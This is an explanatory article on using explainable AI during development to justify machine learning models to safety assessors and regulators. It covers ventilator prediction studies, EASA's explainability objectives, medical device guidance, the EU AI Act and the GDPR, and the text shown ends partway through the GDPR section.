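# Using explainable AI during design to justify model decisions to safety assessors and regulators

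## What a design-time explanation is and what it can justify

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people why a machine learning model gives its outputs. A machine learning model is a program that developers train on past cases, usually with known answers. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Hospitals use such models to read scans, lenders use them to score applicants, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians.

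A design-time explanation is an account of what a model relies on, which its developers produce during development for engineers, assessors or authorities. It can be part of their evidence when, before releasing a model for a cockpit or an intensive care ward, they have to persuade a safety assessor, and often a public authority, that it will behave acceptably. An operational explanation goes to the end user while the system is in use, for example as a line on a clinician's screen about why an alarm has just sounded. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar distinction in its guidance on machine learning.

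### Software without a full specification

In conventional safety-critical software development, engineers write down the requirements, turn them into a design, write code from the design, and test the parts as they join them. At every stage, someone can check the product against the document that came before it. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe a different process in machine learning. Developers choose data, train a model, count its errors, and repeat the process until the errors are few enough.

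Assessors of conventional systems rely on two checks. Verification confirms, through objective evidence, that a product meets its specified requirements. Validation confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use, which includes checking whether the specified requirements were the right ones. For example, a braking controller can pass verification but fail validation if its specification omits braking on ice.

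Both checks need requirements, and a trained model has few. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neural network for intensive care. The network takes 25 features (measurable properties used as input) of a patient on a mechanical ventilator and predicts whether the patient will be ready for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube, within the next hour. Its entire safety requirement is "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Nobody wrote down which combinations of sedation, blood gases and airway pressure count as ready, and there would be little reason to train a network if clinicians could do so in full.

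The network learned some rule from hospital records, and no document exists that a tester could check it against. Engineers can still work from the hazards. Taking the tube out too early may force an urgent re-intubation, and taking it out too late exposes the patient to pneumonia. Engineers can derive requirements on the outputs from these harms, but those requirements don't specify how the model arrives at its outputs. Developers often fall back on human performance as the standard, but Jia and colleagues point out that clinicians vary from one to another and from one day to the next, and may not agree on the best treatment.

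In many industries, safety work ends in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes hazard analyses and test results, and can also include explanations. How much an explanation can justify depends on what kind it is.

### Kinds of explanation and who needs them

Some models are interpretable, meaning that a person can read their structure and needs no separate explanation. Examples are short rule lists, small decision trees, and additive models, which add up one score per feature. Jia and colleagues caution that even these models become hard to interpret when they have more features than anyone can grasp.

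Large neural networks are opaque, so developers use a separate method after training to compute a post-hoc explanation. One common form is the feature attribution, a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to an output. Another is the counterfactual, an input similar to the original for which the model gives a different output. In the ventilator study, changing five entries for one 78-year-old patient, including the result of a spontaneous breathing trial, lowered the network's score for continued ventilation from 0.93 to 0.44, below the 0.5 threshold at which its prediction changes.

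An explanation can cover the whole model, in which case the literature calls it global, or a single output, in which case it is local. McDermid and colleagues match these kinds to the people who want them, and offer the result as an illustration rather than a complete scheme:

| Who | Purpose | When | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before release | Whole model |
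| Company putting the system forward | Confidence, compliance | Before release | Whole model |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After an incident | Whole model and single outputs |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Confidence, control, challenge | With the decision | Whole model and single outputs |
| End user, such as a driver | Control, challenge | With the decision | Single output |
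| Person the decision is about | Challenge | With the decision | Single output |

The table omits developers, who use both kinds of explanation. Jia and colleagues had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready for extubation. The researchers estimated how much each training record had helped or harmed that prediction, and found three failed extubations among the 15 most harmful records. They then excluded all the patients with failed extubations from training. One test patient is a narrow basis for that decision, but the example shows how developers can use a local explanation to make a design choice.

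Design-time explanations also answer different questions from explanations given to the people a model decides about. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) write in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that system builders ask whether the system works as intended and conforms to equality law, while the person affected by a decision wants to know whether they were treated fairly and what would bring a better result next time. An explanation that answers the applicant may be nearly useless to the assessor. "Your income was too low" explains one decision to one person, but an assessor has to judge the model across all applicants.

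Advocates of design-time explanation usually promise trust, accountability and compliance, though these promises rest on different mechanisms. For example, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that explanations let people audit automated systems and so support certification.

Explanations are supposed to build trust by showing what a prediction is based on. An assessor who learns that a model relies on blood oxygen and ignores the patient's ward has a reason for confidence that an accuracy figure does not provide. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. McDermid and colleagues warn that presenting an interpretation as more rigorous than it is will create unjustified trust. Vinuesa and colleagues, though enthusiastic, say that explanations can be illusory and need their own validation.

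Developers are accountable for what a model learns. A feature has a large weight because that weight reduced errors in training, and the developers chose the training data and decided which errors mattered. For example, the developer of an automated car may accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed pedestrians. An explanation can show the consequences of that choice, but a person has to take responsibility for it.

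For compliance, a regulator can use a global explanation to check a model against a rule, such as whether a lending model depends on a legally protected characteristic. This use draws the sharpest dissent. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" and think it has very little value for legislators who want transparency. They would rather have policymakers consider an interpretable model and openly acknowledge any loss of accuracy. They disagree with advocates of post-hoc explanation largely about how far an explanation computed afterwards can substitute for the model itself, which is partly an empirical question.

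These disputes are harder to follow because the field uses its terms inconsistently, according to the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. It defines an AI system as explainable if the particular people it is meant for can understand why it behaves as it does. Transparency is the wider property that relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about a system, which can include its data sources and design choices. A post hoc explanation comes from analysis of a model after training or development, and the model need not be opaque. The specification also splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a system from which a person can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, even if every number inside it can be inspected.

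Other authors draw the distinction differently. Babic and Cohen treat interpretable AI and explainable AI as competing approaches. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems. A reader of a safety case should therefore check what its writers mean by "interpretable" before giving them credit for it.

### From explanation to justification

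An explanation describes a model, while a justification is an argument that the model's reasons are acceptable by an outside standard such as medical knowledge, physics or law. XAI methods only identify what the model relies on. To justify the model, someone must also state what it ought to rely on and judge the difference between the two.

For example, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 intensive care admissions to predict readiness for weaning from the ventilator, and tested them on 231 more. A convolutional network was right 86.5% of the time, and a deep network of another design was right 87.1% of the time. Both scored between 0.93 and 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two networks performed almost equally well on these measures, but a feature attribution showed that they relied on different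 inputs. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance in the convolutional network, whereas age and gender had more in the other. The convolutional network also gave more weight to depth of breath and ventilator mode, which a clinician would normally consider.

A ranking of a model's inputs describes the model, but judging whether the ranking is sensible requires a standard. Jia and colleagues used clinicians' judgement and a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilation, which covers, among other things, whether the patient is cooperative and free of pain and how much oxygen the ventilator supplies. A sedation score and the fraction of inspired oxygen ranked highest in their network, which is consistent with the checklist. Such a match is stronger evidence if the clinicians write down what they expect before they see the ranking, because an expert can find a reason afterwards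 for almost any order of plausible measurements.

Judging whether reliance on age is a fault is harder than it looks. A physician might defend it because older patients recover differently, while a lawyer might still object. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the convolutional network is the less biased of the two models, since making a model blind to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can make it worse. The attribution gave a regulator good reason to ask the developers about the reliance on age, but it did not show whether that reliance was justified.

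Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two properties that critics of algorithms tend to conflate. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand it even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if it relies on statistical relationships about which people have no intuitions, though they may understand the model itself. Describing a model's rules addresses inscrutability but doesn't explain why the model has those rules. In practice, they argue, people judge the model from such a description by intuition, which is "the unacknowledged bridge between a descriptive account and a normative evaluation".

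Intuition is good enough for easy cases. If a weaning model relied on the patient's surname, nobody would need a study to reject it. If it gave weight to the hour of the day, the case would be harder. The hour might stand in for staffing, in which case the pattern would break at a hospital with different shifts, or it might reflect something real about how patients breathe at night. Neither intuition nor the attribution can settle which. Selbst and Barocas observe that machine learning is most valuable for finding true patterns of this sort, which are "not obviously right or wrong, but simply strange".

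Jia and colleagues accept that XAI methods are descriptive, but reply that it is unrealistic to expect them to "close the loop" alone, since clinical judgement does that. The reply is fair for the ventilator network, whose leading features were ones clinicians already believed in, but it doesn't apply to strange cases where clinicians have no settled judgement. For those cases, Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document which alternatives they considered and dropped, and what constraints shaped their choices. Such a record can show due care, which may be much of what a court wants to know, but it is less useful to a safety assessor. Careful people can still train a model on a false relationship, and only evidence from outside the model, such as a physiological study or a trial in a second hospital, would show that the relationship holds.

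In its March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC used "justification" to mean information sufficient to choose a given decision, without assuming that the information affected the system's own decision process. An explanation could express either a justification or the actual causes of the decision. A developer could therefore offer an excellent medical reason for a prediction and call it an explanation, without establishing whether the reason played any part in the computation. Design-time evidence must show both that the model used the stated reasons and that those reasons are acceptable.

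### What testing leaves open

It may seem that an assessor could skip all this and test the model until the results are convincing. The arithmetic shows how far that goes. Suppose that a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate per trial. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

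*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small.

A model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would complete *n* trials without a failure less than one time in twenty, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Three hundred failure-free trials support a bound of about 1%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million failure-free trials, which would take more than five and a half years at one a minute. If one trial fails, the number required rises to about 4.7 million. The weaning networks had 231 test admissions, and if each admission counts as one trial, even a test with no failures would have supported a bound of only 1.3%.

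Running enough trials is also easier than making them independent and representative, as the formula assumes they are. A thousand video frames from one drive on a sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Representative trials have to reflect the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, but developers often test on data from the same source as their training data. Such tests will not expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the development data but has no valid link to it in use. Retraining also produces a new model, so strictly the count of trials starts again.

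Explanations can help engineers judge whether their test data are representative. If an attribution shows that a weaning model depends on the make of the ventilator, engineers have found a likely way for it to fail in hospitals with other machines before a test reveals it, and they know what data to collect next. If the model depends on sedation, oxygen and airway pressure, they have some reason to expect the test results to hold elsewhere, because these factors are relevant to breathing in any hospital.

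No formula turns a feature ranking into a failure probability, because the ranking shows which inputs affect the output, not how often the output is wrong. A model might rely on every feature in the checklist and still combine them wrongly for one patient in fifty. McDermid and colleagues think assurance for machine learning is unlikely ever to match the rigour of the standards for conventional software, and suggest that explainability may therefore play a greater part. This is a reason to seek more kinds of evidence, but it does not make an explanation stronger evidence.

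Jia and colleagues use explanations for clinical validation, to show that the predictions rest on clinically relevant factors and do not lean too heavily on a single feature. They measure performance by error rates, and they see no role for XAI in showing that the software is correctly built and gives repeatable results. Even within clinical validation, they mark the claim of robustness as unfinished because their counterfactuals cover one patient. They add that a model like theirs will often need clinical trials before any hospital relies on it.

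## What safety regulators ask an explanation to show

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles have all written about explanation, in texts that vary widely in detail and legal force. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the fullest account in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper sets out what EASA expects to ask of companies seeking approval for machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance and other safety-related work.

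### The status and reach of EASA's Concept Paper

EASA offers the Concept Paper as a first set of usable objectives. The paper is not law, nor is it definitive guidance yet, and EASA does not guarantee that a company following it will obtain approval. An applicant would still be unwise to ignore it, because EASA may invoke it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will settle a particular question in a certification project.

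Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time.

Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level based on how dangerous its failure would be, with A for the most dangerous. EASA will also at first accept no machine learning components at levels A and B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management, because it has little operating experience with them and no settled way to meet some of the harder objectives. It will accept models trained without labelled answers only at level D. For now, no applicant needs an explanation strong enough to support a neural network in the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

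EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The agency's category of development explainability closely matches design-time explanation, but also serves safety investigators after an incident. EASA wrote nine objectives for it, EXP-01 to EXP-09. For some, the agency added "anticipated means of compliance", an early indication of how an applicant could satisfy them.

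### Stakeholders, needs and methods

The objectives are easier to follow with an example, such as the neural network in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), which finds other aircraft in camera images. The report comes from a project that EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean ran from July 2020 to May 2021. One aim was to find where explanation techniques could fill gaps in the assurance of neural networks. Like the Concept Paper, the report creates no expectation about future certification.

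Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone, other than end users, who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. For the traffic detector, the list might include the engineers who train the network, the authority's certification specialists, maintenance staff and accident investigators. An activation pattern that helps the network's developer may mean nothing to an avionics specialist, so EASA wants the applicant to write down its assumptions about these people's training and skills, where a reviewer can challenge them.

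Under EXP-02, the applicant works out what each of these people needs. EASA names three goals that explanations should at least support: a stronger input-output link, the detection of residual bias in the trained or inference model, and the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA does not elaborate on these goals there, but the reasons it gives elsewhere for wanting explanations help clarify them.

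EASA wants developers to establish causal relationships between a model's input and its output, which would restore some of the traceability lost when engineers stop writing rules by hand. For the detector, developers would have to show that a detection depends on the aircraft in the picture. Showing that detections and aircraft usually occur together would not be enough, because a network that responded to contrails would also pass that check on many days.

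Bias here means a systematic error, which need not involve people. For example, the detector might do worse on white aircraft against cloud because the training images contained few of them. Such bias is residual if it remains after the applicant's earlier work on the data. Bias can also enter late, when engineers convert the model into the inference model that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion.

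Explanations are weakest as evidence that a model has no unintended behaviour. In conventional software, a reviewer can look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement. A neural network's behaviour isn't written in lines that can be checked this way, so engineers have to examine it one input at a time. An explanation can show that the detector responds to dirt on the lens, but a hundred explanations that show nothing unusual don't prove that it has no other unintended responses.

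In EXP-03, EASA asks the applicant to identify and document the methods that will meet these needs. EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole machine learning component from explanations of a single output, and wants applicants to make clear which one they are explaining. It uses "post hoc" only for explanations of a single output, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

EASA refers to the project with Daedalean for examples of methods. To examine an image network as a whole, engineers can visualise the filters it has learned or find the inputs that most strongly activate one part of it. To explain a single output, they can compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the result. They can also use a local approximation, which is a simpler model that approximates the network's behaviour near one input. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change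 with research.

EASA sets no minimum quality for a method. If an applicant computed a saliency map for every detection and documented the procedure carefully, the authority would still have to decide whether the maps were faithful and whether the highlighted pixels were acceptable. Under the agency's definition, the information should be reliable, but under EXP-03 the applicant defines "reliable" and says how to test it.

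### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA makes all of this depend on learning assurance. This is the planned work an applicant does to justify confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements, works on new data and withstands disturbances. EASA writes that explainability "is impractical" without that confidence.

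Cima and colleagues describe the process as W-shaped. Engineers start from the component's requirements, collect and label data to match them, choose candidate designs and measures of success, and train the model. They check the model on test data not used in training. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still has the required properties. After an independent check of the data and the learning, the engineers return to the requirements of the whole system.

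EASA gives little argument for putting learning assurance first, but a simple example supports doing so. Suppose the people who labelled the detector's images overlooked helicopters. The network learns to ignore helicopters, and because the same people labelled the test set, each missed helicopter counts as a correct result. Saliency maps of the detections would highlight aeroplanes every time and look excellent, because the fault lies in images where there is no detection to explain. Checking the data against the requirements would find the fault far more directly.

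EASA also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, and acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. In practice, engineers will repeat the training and explanation steps. When an explanation exposes a weakness in the training data, they correct the data and retrain, and the earlier explanations no longer describe the current model.

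EASA also indicates which objectives an applicant should revisit when it reuses a model. For a new application, the applicant should revisit all nine. For a new installation or development environment, it should revisit the choice of methods under EXP-03, but not the list of stakeholders and needs. For a new hardware platform, it doesn't need to revisit any of the first three. This is slightly at odds with the goal of finding bias in the inference model, which may have to be converted again for the new platform.

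The agency accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to satisfy every objective. When they can't, it looks for measures that reduce the remaining risk. For the traffic detector, one measure might be a separate receiver that picks up other aircraft's transponder signals.

### Confidence, monitoring and recording

The other six objectives require functions that work while the system is in use. These functions are closer to instrumentation than to an explanation of why the model produced an output. Under EXP-04, the system must indicate how much confidence to place in its output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. A network's raw score doesn't automatically qualify. It should be read as a probability only if it matches how often the network is right, so that about nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct.

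Under EXP-05, the system monitors whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. A range check would catch a single frame darker than the domain allows. Only a distribution check would reveal that haze was far more common over a month than the developers assumed, if every frame was within limits. Under EXP-06, the system also monitors whether its outputs stay within stated performance boundaries, and EXP-07 extends this monitoring to the level of confidence. EXP-08 lists the results of all three monitors among the data to record.

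EXP-09 calls for a means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends operators to use this data to monitor the safety of their operations, the applicant to watch for drift from its design assumptions, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents. Operators and applicants need enough data to identify a deviation, when it occurred and how severe it was, and to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. Investigators also need airborne systems to store their data in crashworthy memory, and tools to convert that data into a form people can analyse.

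Designers need to decide during design what data the aircraft will record. If it stores the detector's outputs but discards the images, investigators won't be able to compute later why the detector missed another aircraft.

### From concept paper to rule

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal, listed as NPA 2025-07 in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, also includes draft means of compliance and guidance. EASA consults on draft rules before it issues Opinions and Decisions, and it took comments on the whole package until 10 March 2026.

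In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA names explainability among the key elements of the proposed framework. When it elaborates, it stresses operational explainability, so that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. EASA also says it will initially limit the criticality of AI systems, as in the Concept Paper, and will not permit models that keep learning in service. This ban keeps design-time explanations, which describe one version of a model, from going out of date with every update.

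The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, that would exclude most deep neural networks. EASA's approach in the Concept Paper, which is to make systems as explainable as practicable and reduce the remaining risk, would allow some of them.

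On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), symbolic AI (which reasons over explicit knowledge), and Level 3 systems with full authority to act (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. An unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA has kept the split between development and operational explainability. According to the post, EASA also treats the operational design domain as a proxy for traceability, so a developer who cannot show which rule produced an output can at least show that the output arose within the declared conditions.

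EASA's emphasis may be shifting. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, whereas its 2024 definition was about how the application produces its results. EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Explanations come up under the human role, while the questions on assurance deal with data and verified performance. A four-page paper for other countries' authorities is weak evidence of a change in policy, but an applicant planning to submit a large file of feature attributions would benefit from asking EASA early how it will use them.

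AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale that this notice would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. That is a large task, since EASA's terms of reference list rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, ground equipment and aerodromes. The second notice had not appeared by 20 July 2026. EASA's consultation list up to that date has two notices from 2026, on aerodromes and on environmental standards for aircraft, and the September conference paper mentions no second notice on AI. Issue 2 is still the latest version of the Concept Paper that EASA has finalised, and EXP-01 to EXP-09 remain guidance.

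### Medical devices

Medical device regulators concentrate on evidence about a model's outputs and on what manufacturers tell users, but one binding rule in the United States concerns explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not legally a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. The rule concerns explanations given during use, but it also affects design, because choosing an interpretable model may help determine whether the product needs the regulator's clearance. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a network that reads scans is still a device however well its developers explain it.

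For software that is a device, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published guidance on clinical evaluation in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as its own non-binding guidance the same year. Manufacturers should supply evidence on three points:

- **Valid clinical association:** the software's output has an accepted link to the clinical condition it is meant to address.
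- **Analytical validation:** the software processes its input correctly and produces accurate, reliable output.
- **Clinical validation:** using that output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients.

"Clinical association" concerns a model's output and does not require the model to rely on medically sensible inputs. For a network that predicts readiness for extubation, the manufacturer would show that a readiness score is related to whether patients can safely have the tube removed, using published research, clinical guidelines or a study of its own. A network could meet that standard and still compute the score partly from the make of the ventilator. An explanation can show which inputs the network uses, and Jia and colleagues placed theirs under clinical validation.

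In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued joint principles on transparency for machine learning devices. They describe transparency as clear communication of appropriate information, including a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand that logic. Because the principles include logic only when it is available, the maker of an opaque model can follow them by communicating the other information well. An assessor who wants to know why the model works has to request information beyond what the principles recommend.

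### Road vehicles, rail and space

For road vehicles, the main text is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a voluntary specification on safety and artificial intelligence from the International Organization for Standardization. It supplements the established standards for vehicle electronics and covers the risk that an AI component's errors will make the vehicle behave dangerously. Developers derive safety requirements for the component and build an assurance argument, with evidence, that they have met them. An explanation such as a heat map can support a particular claim in this argument, for instance that a pedestrian detector does not depend on the presence of a pavement, but it adds nothing if it isn't tied to a claim.

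SAFEXPLAIN, a research project on road, rail and space systems, is trying to make explanation part of development from the start. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, a notice for one of the project's webinars, describes work on a safety management framework and a software architecture, and on deep learning components built to fit them. The notice reports no test results, and according to it there is still no systematic way to integrate explanation methods into the machine learning lifecycle when safety is at stake.

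Developers need to know which of these texts can stop a product and which merely indicate what an assessor is likely to ask:

| Text | Status | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for software whose basis clinicians can review | Binding law | Helps decide whether the software is a medical device |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance | EASA can invoke it in a certification project |
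| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Draft | None until EASA adopts it |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Early sign of later expectations |
| IMDRF guidance on clinical evaluation | International guidance | Gives a structure for clinical evidence |
| Joint transparency principles of 2024 | Non-binding principles | Guide what manufacturers tell users |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Applies if the developer or its customer adopts it |

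### Turning "explainable" into a test

The requirement "the detector shall be explainable" can't be tested as written. EASA observes that people must define specific criteria for explainability before they can measure it. For explanations to end users, it proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It offers no matching list for design-time explanations, so the applicant has to supply the detail.

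EXP-01 to EXP-03 cover most of what is missing. The audience could be the applicant's own safety engineers and the authority's machine learning specialists. They need explanations because a detector that relies on contrails or the shape of the horizon may miss an aircraft when those cues are absent. The explanations cover the inference model's behaviour across the operational design domain, because a good explanation of one detection gives little evidence about the next flight.

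A counterfactual test gives a plainer result than a saliency map, which the applicant would first have to show was faithful and someone would then have to judge by eye for each image. Engineers take an image in which the detector has correctly found an aircraft, and replace the aircraft with the background visible in neighbouring frames. If the detection remains, it depended on something else. If it disappears, the edit itself may have disrupted the network, so the engineers make the same edit to an equal area of nearby background, leaving the aircraft in place. The detection should remain after this second edit.

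The pass criterion needs a number, which the applicant and the authority should agree before the test. Say that they can tolerate a detection surviving the removal of the aircraft in fewer than 5% of encounters. In practice, that figure would come from the hazard analysis. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer such failures in 300 independent encounters would be

P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(300, *i*) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

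where C(300, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* encounters out of 300. For *k* = 8 the chance is 3.4%, and for *k* = 9 it is 6.5%. Eight failures is therefore the most that the applicant can allow if a detector at the 5% limit is to have less than a one in twenty chance of passing. With only 59 encounters, it could allow none.

The test covers only aircraft that the detector has already found, so the specification also needs a separate requirement on how many it may miss. The line on explainability could then read:

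> Before release, the applicant shall show its safety engineers and the authority's machine learning specialists that the detector's correct detections depend on the visible aircraft. The applicant shall test the inference model on 300 correct detections, each from a different flight, sampled across the operational design domain. In one copy of each image, it shall replace the aircraft with background. In another copy, it shall make the same edit to an equal area of nearby background. The model passes if at most eight detections remain after the first edit and at most eight disappear after the second.

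## What the law asks when a model decides about a person

When a model helps to decide who gets a loan, a job or a phone contract, the law gives rights to the applicant as well as powers to authorities. The applicant receives an operational explanation after the model is released, but the developer has to prepare for it beforehand. A lender can't explain a refusal if its system didn't record the inputs, or if nobody can extract a reliable reason from the model.

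### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which the National Law Review divides into two groups. The first is AI used as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. A provider develops or commissions a system and releases it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system professionally, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

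The main duties to explain are these:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must explain | To whom | What the developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | How the system works and how the provider built and tested it | Authorities and assessment bodies | Technical documentation |
| Article 13 | Provider | How to interpret the output and use it properly | Deployer | Instructions for use, and a design that makes the output interpretable |
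| Article 14 | Provider and deployer | What the system can and cannot do | People who oversee it | Controls to override and stop the system, and guidance on reading its output |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Person affected | A way to record the inputs, output, model version and human steps for each case |

Annex IV comes closest to requiring a design-time explanation. The provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its different parameters. It must also record any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For a credit model, the provider might write that developers trained it to predict default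 within two years, explain why they chose two years, and describe how much each input matters.

Reading "parameters" as the relevance of the inputs makes more sense than reading it as a network's weights, because an authority would learn almost nothing from a list of a million weights. A global feature attribution is an obvious way to report that relevance.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, the system's capability to provide information relevant to explaining that output. The words "where applicable" seem to allow a system without an explanation function, if deployers can interpret its output in another way. A well-calibrated probability of default, with a clear account of when it becomes unreliable, might be enough.

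Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. This is the closest the Act comes to discussing techniques. Neither the four articles nor Annex IV names an explanation method or specifies how faithful an explanation must be. A provider could submit a rule list, an attribution or a set of counterfactuals, but would have to argue that it is adequate.

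Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that uses an AI system's output to make a decision affecting them. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a recruiter uses a model to rank applicants and interviews the top twenty, the recruiter would have to explain the ranking, the cut-off and anything a person did before or after the ranking. The duty falls on the recruiter, who can meet it only if the developer's system recorded the ranking and what went into it.

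This right may matter little for lenders. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These duties are in Articles 8 to 27, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is outside that range, so a deployer shouldn't assume that it was postponed too.

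The underlying duties have not changed. A team that chooses a model in 2026 for release in 2028 should write down its reasons now, because they will be hard to reconstruct later for Annex IV. It should also check any attribution before putting it in the file, because authorities can fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover for supplying misleading information.

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

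The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how academics argued for years about whether these words created a right to an explanation.

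The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had failed to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

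CK then tried to have that ruling enforced, and a Vienna court had to work out what the company should hand over. An expert it appointed proposed a long list:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- scores produced under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the company's account

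The Court of Justice held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in obtaining the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. A company must provide an explanation even when the process is complex.

A complex formula or algorithm fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasons that the right exists to give a person the explanation she needs to contest the decision, and an algorithm she cannot follow does not help her do that. A national court could instead find it sufficient for the company to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual in machine learning.

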